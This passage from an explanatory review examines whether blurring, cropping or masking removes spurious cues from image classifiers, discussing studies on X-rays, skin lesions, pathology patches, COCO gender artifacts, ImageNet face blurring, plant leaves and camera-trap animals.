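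Dark corners also explain less of the original failure than the headline figures suggest. Accuracy was only 58% on images whose dark corners covered less than 1% of the picture, so most of the fall from 82% must have another cause, such as a difference between the images in the two sets.

The heat maps improved more than accuracy did. Pewton and colleagues measured how bright each map was inside the lens circle and subtracted its brightness outside. For medium corners, filling in raised this difference from −41 to +9, on a scale where full brightness is 255. The response had moved to the lesion, but accuracy rose by only one point.

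Blurring would probably leave large dark corners mostly intact. When Pewton and colleagues raised the contrast, many of the black areas showed faint patterns, perhaps from light leaking out of the dermatoscope. The study leaves open whether the network responds to these patterns or to the darkness. Blurring only the corners could settle this, because it would erase the patterns and keep the darkness.

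### Chest X-rays with the lungs hidden

A more drastic edit hides the part of the image that contains the disease. In *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, Maguolo and Nanni (2020) blacked out the centre of each X-ray, which removed most of the lungs, and trained classifiers on what remained. The results were similar to those for full images. They infer that several ways of testing COVID-19 detectors are unfair, because a network can score well using patterns unrelated to the disease.

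The experiment shows that the label can still be predicted after the edit, because the edges of these images contain enough information. It is weaker evidence about a classifier trained on whole X-rays, which might use the lungs when they are visible. In practice, blurring or removing a text marker may leave many other cues around the lungs.

Sourget and colleagues extended this design in *Mask of truth* (2024). They trained and tested classifiers on X-rays with the lungs hidden and on X-rays that showed only the lungs, and did the same with the optic disc in eye images. They also enlarged the masks step by step, which helps because an enlarged heart changes the outline of the lungs, and a larger mask hides that outline.

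### Race in every part of the X-ray

Some cues have no specific location to blur. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict a patient's self-reported race (Black, White or Asian) from an X-ray, which radiologists generally can't do. The networks reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99, including on X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training data.

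These networks predict race and are used for auditing. An earlier version of the study, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), gives detailed results for networks trained and tested at different resolutions. The table shows how well the networks distinguished each racial group from the others.

| Resolution | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
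| 8 × 8 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 32 × 32 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 80 × 80 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 160 × 160 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 512 × 512 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

A chest image reduced to 4 by 4 pixels has only 16 grey values and doesn't look like a chest, but it still contains some information about the patient's race. At resolutions high enough for a radiologist to make a diagnosis, coarsening removes almost none of that information.

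Filtering gave a similar result. Networks given only a narrow band of low frequencies reached an AUC of 0.86 for White patients, and those given only a narrow band of high frequencies reached 0.84. The AUC was still 0.82 when nearly everything between the lowest and highest frequencies was removed. Performance under low-pass filtering fell sharply only when the images were visibly very blurred.

Blurring the test images without retraining had a much larger effect. The AUC fell from between 0.93 and 0.94 to between 0.59 and 0.64 according to the supplement of *Reading Race*, although the main text gives 0.64 to 0.72. Part of the fall probably occurred because the model had not been trained on blurred images, so the fall likely overstates how much information the blur removed.

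Banerjee and colleagues also divided each X-ray into nine squares. When they blacked out any one square and retrained the network, the AUC for White patients stayed at 0.90 or 0.91. Networks trained on a single square scored between 0.60 for the bottom centre and 0.88 for the top centre. The cue was spread across the image, so blurring one region couldn't remove it.

### Anatomy or machine settings?

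Nobody has fully explained what the networks detect when they predict race. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), a panel of experts examined image changes that altered a network's predictions of race. The predicted probability that a patient was Black rose when the bones were more conspicuous and the collarbones lower. But bones can't be the whole explanation, because Gichoya and colleagues clipped the brightest pixels, which contain most of the bone, and still obtained an AUC of 0.96 for Black patients.

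Another possibility, which Lotter argues for in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024), is that hospitals image different groups under different conditions. One such condition is the direction of the beam, which passes from front to back in most images of patients too ill to stand. In the figures from *Using generative AI*, the beam passed from front to back in 75.9% of White patients' images and 68.9% of Black patients' images. A rule based on that difference alone would have an AUC of only 0.535, so other settings would have to contribute much more.

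Gichoya and colleagues' networks predicted race across hospitals, and also when all the images came from one hospital and one type of equipment, which is evidence against a purely technical explanation. *RadDiff* (2026), which describes differences between sets of X-rays in words, nevertheless attributes race prediction largely to non-biological factors. It compares images that a classifier confidently labelled White or Asian, which can suggest such factors but can't establish which ones the classifier used.

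A difference in exposure changes the brightness or contrast of the whole image, and blurring mostly preserves that change. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) discarded the structure of the image and kept only the number of pixels at each grey level. Race was still detectable. If those counts differ between racial groups because of exposure, standardising how hospitals take and process X-rays would be more promising than blurring.

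### Does a diagnostic classifier use race?

Banerjee and colleagues froze a network trained to detect disease and trained a new final layer to predict race from its features. The AUC was between 0.80 and 0.86, so the features contained information about race.

Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, recount a finding by Glocker and colleagues that diagnostic networks encoded race about as strongly as a network trained on ordinary photographs. General-purpose image features can apparently reveal race without any training that rewards it, so finding that a diagnostic network encodes race is far from enough to show that it uses race.

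Some evidence suggests that models use demographic cues when they diagnose. MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, which Everyday AI reposted, describes research in which the models that predicted demographics best also had the largest differences in diagnostic performance between groups. This is a correlation across models, and something else about those models could have caused both.

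Sutariya and Petersen tested whether simple edits make race harder to read from a diagnostic network. They trained DenseNet-121 networks on 34,400 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a hospital collection, and applied the same edit in training and testing. One edit hid everything except the lungs and a margin around them, another cropped the image to a box around the lungs, and a third evened out contrast in small tiles. They also trained the race-predicting layer on MIMIC-CXR, then tested the networks and this layer on both MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. The last column gives the average difference in diagnostic AUC between racial groups.

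| Edit | Race, MIMIC-CXR | Race, CheXpert | Diagnosis, MIMIC-CXR | Diagnosis, CheXpert | Group difference, CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Masking | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.759 | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| Cropping | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.763 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| Contrast | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.765 | 0.738 | 0.071 |

One study recommends cropping because it made race harder to predict on CheXpert and barely affected diagnosis. But cropping made no difference to race prediction on MIMIC-CXR, where the features clearly still held information about race. The lower score on CheXpert could mean that the features held less of this information, or that the layer trained to predict race transferred less well to another hospital's cropped images. Training a new race-prediction layer on CheXpert would distinguish between these explanations.

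Masking reduced race prediction on CheXpert more than any other edit, but it worsened diagnosis and left the difference in diagnostic performance between groups unchanged, so making race harder to predict didn't make the classifier fairer. Cropping reduced the group difference on CheXpert from 0.078 to 0.068, but on MIMIC-CXR the difference rose from 0.033 to 0.035. Sutariya and Petersen give no margins of error for these differences, so the changes may be noise.

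Race was much harder to predict from Sutariya and Petersen's network trained on unedited images than from the one in *Reading Race*, although both used the same architecture and image collection. Sutariya and Petersen used only frontal images, one per patient, and a test set with equal numbers of cases of each disease in each racial group. Choices like these may affect how easily race can be predicted more than the edits did.

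### The amount of tissue in a patch

Blurring is least suited to removing a cue that consists of a total or an average. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Patch-wise Tumor Classification on High-Resolution Multimodal Images*, Asaad, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2025) cut large microscope images into small patches and labelled a patch "tumour" if it contained at least one tumour pixel. Tumour patches tended to be full of tissue, while most other patches were largely black background. A network could therefore do well by estimating how much tissue a patch contained.

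The patches fall into four groups, based on their label and on whether tissue covers more than a threshold share of the patch. At a 10% threshold, an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 had 93.5% accuracy averaged over the two classes but 63.8% on its worst group. At a 3% threshold, worst-group accuracy was 48.9%.

Part of that failure may occur because tumour patches with little tissue contain only a few tumour pixels, which would be hard to find even for a network that ignored the amount of tissue. The amount of tissue also isn't an entirely spurious cue, because a patch without tissue can't contain a tumour.

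Asaad and colleagues didn't test blurring, but its effect on their cue, the amount of tissue in a patch, is fairly predictable. Suppose tissue has an average brightness of 120 and the background is black. A patch with 5% tissue then has an average brightness of 6, and a patch with 60% tissue has an average of 72. Blurring leaves these averages essentially unchanged, as does shrinking the patch to a single pixel if the software averages the pixels. The cue would survive, while the fine structure that distinguishes tumour from healthy tissue would disappear. A network trained on blurred patches would probably rely on the amount of tissue even more.

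The remedy they tested changes how training weighs the images instead. Their method, GERNE, computes the direction in which to adjust the network's weights from two batches of images. One batch has the usual link between tissue and label, giving direction g_b, and the other has a weaker link, giving g_lb. The method then moves past the less biased direction:

g = g_lb + β(g_lb − g_b),

where β controls how far it goes. Worst-group accuracy rose to 80.9% with the 10% threshold and 76.4% with the 3% threshold.

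More than half of that improvement came from changing how the network was selected. Asaad and colleagues also used ordinary training but chose the version of the network with the best worst-group accuracy on validation images, instead of the best average over classes. This alone raised worst-group accuracy to 73.5% and 69.5%. GERNE added about 7 points in each case and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 and 4.3 points. Both approaches left the amount of tissue fully visible, so they can reduce the network's reliance on this cue but can't remove the cue itself.

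## What happens in images of people, plants and wild animals?

In photographs of people, leaves and animals, a spurious cue can be the image's overall colour, which blurring preserves. Some cues are also on the object itself, such as the light falling on a leaf.

### Guessing gender from a list of objects

Blurring or blacking out the people in a photograph is a simple way to try to keep their gender from influencing which objects a program lists. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, tried several versions of this on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise objects, then trained a second network to predict the person's gender from the first network's object scores. Half of the test pictures showed men and half showed women, so random guessing would score 50%.

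Object scores can reveal gender even if the recogniser ignores people, because some objects, such as plates, appear more often with women in COCO. To allow for this, Wang and colleagues took the correct object labels, added random errors until the labels were as inaccurate as the recogniser, and guessed gender from the altered labels. The table gives the accuracy of these guesses as a baseline. The last column is mean average precision, a standard score for object recognition.

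| Edit | Gender guessed from object scores | Baseline | Object recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 60.5% | 58.2 |
| Faces blacked out | 69.5% | 60.2% | 55.9 |
| People blurred | 68.2% | 60.0% | 55.1 |
| People blacked out along their outlines | 65.7% | 59.8% | 53.8 |
| Boxes around people blacked out | 64.0% | 58.7% | 47.4 |

Blacking out faces barely helped, and blurring whole people narrowed the gap to the baseline only from 9.9 points to 8.2. Blacking out a box around each person narrowed it to 5.3 points, but object recognition fell by nearly 11 points, probably because the box also hides what the person is holding or wearing. The smallest gap, 4.6 points, came from training the recogniser on unaltered pictures to make gender harder for an opposing network to predict from the recogniser's last convolutional layer. Object recognition then fell by only 1.9 points.

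Balancing the data so that men and women appeared about equally often with every labelled object didn't help, and the gap was still 10.4 points. Wang and colleagues suspect the recogniser uses unlabelled things, such as children, who appear more often with women.

The gap doesn't cleanly measure how much the recogniser relies on such cues, because the second network received exact scores from the recogniser but only yes-or-no labels for the baseline. A low score for "handbag" carries information that a yes-or-no label omits, so part of the gap may come from this difference in format. Wang and colleagues also don't make clear whether they retrained the recogniser on each kind of edited picture. If they didn't, some of the loss in object recognition came from the recogniser's unfamiliarity with blurs and black shapes.

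### What the rest of the picture reveals

Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, asked how much information about gender remains after such edits. For most edits, they trained a new ResNet-50 to predict gender from edited pictures and tested it on pictures edited the same way, so these networks are audit classifiers. The gender labels record how other people described the person pictured.

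| What the network saw (COCO) | AUC |
|---|---|
| Whole picture | 0.934 |
| Person on a black background | 0.927 |
| Picture with the person blacked out along the outline | 0.796 |
| White silhouette of the person on black | 0.748 |
| Picture with a black box over the person | 0.708 |
| Picture reduced to 28 × 28, in colour | 0.619 |
| Picture reduced to 7 × 7, in colour | 0.592 |
| White box in place of the person, on black | 0.580 |
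| Mean colour only (a simpler classifier) | 0.580 |
| Picture reduced to 28 × 28, in grey | 0.519 |

The silhouette alone gave an AUC of 0.748, presumably because it shows hair, clothing and pose. Blurring a figure keeps much of its silhouette and the colours of its clothes, which probably explains why blurring people had so little effect in the earlier experiment. Even the white box was somewhat informative, because women tended to fill more of the picture than men (18% of its area compared with 13%).

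At 28 by 28 pixels, nearly all the remaining information was in the colour. Meister and colleagues suggest that many pictures of men show grassy sports fields, while many pictures of women are close-ups of people with lighter skin. Coarsening the picture and removing its colour together nearly removed the attribute, but doing so would also make most objects unrecognisable.

Chest X-rays, by contrast, still revealed race when reduced to 4 by 4 grey pixels. One likely reason is that people in COCO can appear anywhere in the image, while X-rays show the body in a standard position, so each pixel covers roughly the same anatomy in every patient.

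The cues appeared in more than one image collection. A network trained on COCO pictures with boxes over the people scored 0.607 on OpenImages, another large collection, compared with 0.633 for a network trained on OpenImages itself.

Meister and colleagues write that hiding the person shifts the source of gender information to the background. Their measurements show that the information survives there, but not that an object recogniser would shift to using it, since a recogniser, unlike their networks, doesn't have to predict gender. They also found that a list of which of COCO's 80 object types were present predicted gender with an AUC of 0.754. Editing the people can't remove that information, and hiding the objects would defeat the purpose of an object recogniser.

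They also examined a version of the opposing-network method that blacks out parts of the picture, and found that 76.8% of the removed pixels were in the background. The background fills most of the picture, and the method removed about 20% of it. If people cover 15% of a typical picture, these figures imply that the method removed about 35% of the pixels showing people, so it favoured removing people to some extent.

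### Blurred faces in ImageNet

Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021), in *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, blurred faces for privacy, not to remove a cue. Only three of the thousand ImageNet classes are kinds of people, but 17% of the images contain at least one face. The researchers trained 15 kinds of network on original images, on images with blurred faces and on images with grey patches over the faces, and tested each network on images of the same kind. Average accuracy was 70.0% with original images, 69.4% with blurred faces and 69.1% with grey patches.

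Such small losses don't show that the networks ignored faces. Faces appear in 59% of clothing pictures and 1.7% of bird pictures, so the presence of a face is a useful clue to the class, and a blurred face still provides it. The strength of the blur depends on the size of the largest face. For a face 60 pixels wide and 80 high, σ is about 10 pixels, which leaves 58% of the contrast of a pattern that repeats once across the face's width. A head-shaped patch of skin colour remains on top of the body. The grey patch hides the face completely but still shows which pictures contained one.

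Yang and colleagues also tested blurring only the training images or only the test images. They measured top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the true class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes. Blurring both sets of images lowered this accuracy by 0.4 points on average. Blurring only the training images lowered it by about 0.7 points, as did blurring only the test images, though the test-only figure comes from a different set of networks.

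The colour of the patch also affects the accuracy of networks trained on original images. Their average top-5 accuracy was 90.7% on unedited images, 89.6% with grey patches over the faces and 89.2% with blue ones. Both patches hide the same pixels, so at least 0.4 points of the loss with blue patches came from the patch itself rather than the missing face.

Accuracy fell much more where a face overlapped the object, because the blur also covered part of the object. Top-5 accuracy fell by 8.7 points for masks and 8.9 for harmonicas.

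A large change in accuracy for one class is weak evidence that a classifier has come to rely on a different cue. When faces were blurred, top-1 accuracy fell by 12.8 points for Eskimo dogs and rose by 16.9 points for Siberian huskies, although most of these pictures contain no human face. Top-5 accuracy barely changed for either breed. The dogs look so alike that the choice between them is almost arbitrary, and the networks trained on blurred faces chose husky more often.

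### Eyes blurred only at test time

In *Analyzing Covariate Influence on Gender and Race Prediction from Near-Infrared Ocular Images*, Bobeldyk and Ross (2018) trained gender and race classifiers on sharp photographs of single eyes and blurred only the test images, which were 400 by 340 pixels. Each task had two classes with equal numbers of people, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Blur of the test images | Gender | Race |
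|---|---|---|
| None | 85.9% | 89.8% |
| σ = 2 | 83.1% | 83.1% |
| σ = 4 | 78.6% | 64.8% |
| σ = 10 | 70.8% | 57.2% |

They conclude that the cues to race are much finer than those to gender. That may be right, but some of the loss may come from testing the classifier on images unlike those it was trained on, as with the X-rays blurred only at test time.

A classifier trained on blurred eyes might do much better than 64.8% at σ = 4. The original classifier applies eight small filters around each pixel and records only whether each response is above zero. Blurring weakens the responses, but a weak positive response still counts as positive. After a strong blur, the recorded signs therefore reflect broad shading, and the classifier applies rules to them that it learned from fine texture.

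Another comparison in the same paper gives the conclusion some support. For left eyes, race was easier to predict from the finely textured iris (88.9%) than from the area around it (82.6%), while gender was easier to predict from the surrounding area (82.2% against 78.9%). With a different texture measure, however, race was also slightly easier to predict from the surrounding area.

### Eight pixels from a picture of a leaf

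PlantVillage, published in 2015, is the largest and most studied collection of plant disease photographs. Each leaf lies on a uniform background with no scenery, but *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset* (2022) describes a model that learned to predict the labels from eight background pixels per image. Eight colour pixels contain 24 numbers, compared with 150,528 for a colour picture 224 pixels wide and high.

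The study attributes this to capture bias, meaning differences in how people took the photographs. For example, if someone photographed all the leaves with one disease on the same afternoon, those pictures would share the same light. Eight pixels can record a difference in brightness or colour but very little texture. Blurring a uniform background would leave that difference intact.

Removing the background doesn't remove the bias either, according to the same study. This is probably because the light that changes the background's colour also falls on the leaf. If so, pasting the leaf onto a different background would break only part of the link between lighting and disease. The eight-pixel test measures how well the label can be predicted from those pixels, not how much a disease classifier trained on whole pictures relies on the background.

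*Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection Using EfficientNet-B0* (2026) proposes testing on the original pictures, the leaf alone and the background alone, then combining the results into one coefficient of background dependence. It claims to be the first to measure background bias in this field, though the eight-pixel study had already measured a form of it.

The three conditions can't test for reliance on lighting, because a classifier that does well on the leaf alone may be recognising either the disease or the light on the leaf. Photographs from fields would be a better test, since there is no reason to expect the light there to follow the same pattern, though a drop in accuracy still wouldn't identify the cause.

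### Animals in front of a new camera

A camera trap takes pictures when something warm or moving passes. Because the camera is fixed in place, nearly the same scene appears behind every animal it photographs. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used these repeated backgrounds to test whether classifiers can recognise familiar species in unfamiliar places. They used 57,868 images from 20 cameras in the American Southwest, training classifiers on ten of the sites and testing them on nine others.

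On whole images, accuracy fell from 80.9% at the training sites to 59.0% at new ones. When the classifier was trained and tested on crops around the animals, accuracy fell from 91.9% to 80.4%. Cropping therefore halved the loss, from 22 percentage points to about 11. However, the error rate at new sites was 2.2 times the rate at training sites with whole images, and slightly more, 2.4 times, with crops.

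In *Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization*, Vyskočil and Picek (2024) repeated the comparison on the same collection with newer networks and added a third condition. They cropped each animal using MegaDetector, a detector built for camera traps, and then used a general segmentation model to remove the background left in the crop. Each table cell gives accuracy at the training sites, then at the new location.

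| Network | Whole image | Cropped | Cropped and segmented |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEiT | 84.4% / 54.4% | 89.6% / 75.2% | 87.3% / 70.8% |
| BEiTV2 | 85.9% / 53.0% | 90.1% / 75.0% | 89.2% / 75.5% |
| EfficientViT | 83.5% / 60.4% | 87.2% / 76.9% | 85.5% / 74.2% |
| Average loss | 28.7 points | 13.3 points | 13.8 points |

The new-location figures may not hold at other sites, because they come from the collection's validation images, and in Beery and colleagues' split, all the validation images from new places come from a single camera. If that site is unusual, the loss there could be larger or smaller than at other sites.

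As with the dogs in Spawrious, cropping also shows the network the animal in more detail. Accuracy rose by 4 points at the training sites, where the background was still a helpful cue, and by 20 points at the new site. The extra detail must account for some of both gains, but we can't tell how much from these figures. Lowering each crop's resolution to match the animal's resolution in the whole image would separate the effect of added detail from that of reducing the background.

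The choice of network mattered about as much as cropping. On whole images, ResNeXt, a convolutional network, was the most accurate of nine networks at the training sites (86.8%) but the least accurate at the new site (35.8%). EfficientViT scored 60.4% at the new site.

Removing the remaining background brought no consistent further benefit. One possible explanation is that the segmentation model, which began to fail on infrared pictures and small animals, cut away parts of the animal along with the scene. Another is that much of the remaining difference between sites lies in the animal's own pixels. Some cameras use infrared light and others a white flash, which changes the animal's colour and contrast. Sites also differ in weather and camera angle.

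The mix of species at each site could also contribute. Beery and colleagues doubt that it explains the loss, because the overall mix was similar at training and new sites. But the mix differs from site to site, which the overall totals may not show. If one infrared camera photographed mostly coyotes, a network could learn to associate that camera's tint with coyotes, and the tint would remain after both cropping and segmentation. The argument from overall totals also doesn't apply to a test at a single new site. Neither study varies the lighting, camera and species separately, so how much each contributes is unknown.

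### Detail, colour and the whole scene

These collections differ in where the cue lies, so blurring the background would probably affect each differently. The third column below is a prediction, since none of these studies blurred only the background.

| Images | Where the cue lies | What a background blur would probably leave | What the studies measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in COCO | Mostly in detail and outlines, partly in nearby objects and colour | The sharp person, large objects and the scene's colour | Readability, from pictures or from a recogniser's scores |
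| Leaves in PlantVillage | Colour or brightness, in the background and probably on the leaf | Almost all of it | Readability |
| Camera-trap animals | The whole scene, and probably the camera and lighting | Broad light and dark areas, and the infrared tint | Accuracy at new sites, which is indirect evidence of reliance |

Camera traps offer the best opportunity to measure reliance on the background directly. They often fire when no animal is present, so they also produce empty pictures of the same scenes. An engineer could use these for a swap test, pasting an animal from one camera into an empty picture from another and matching day with day and infrared with infrared. Repeating the test with blurred backgrounds would show whether the classifier still responds to the site when the branches and rocks can't be seen.
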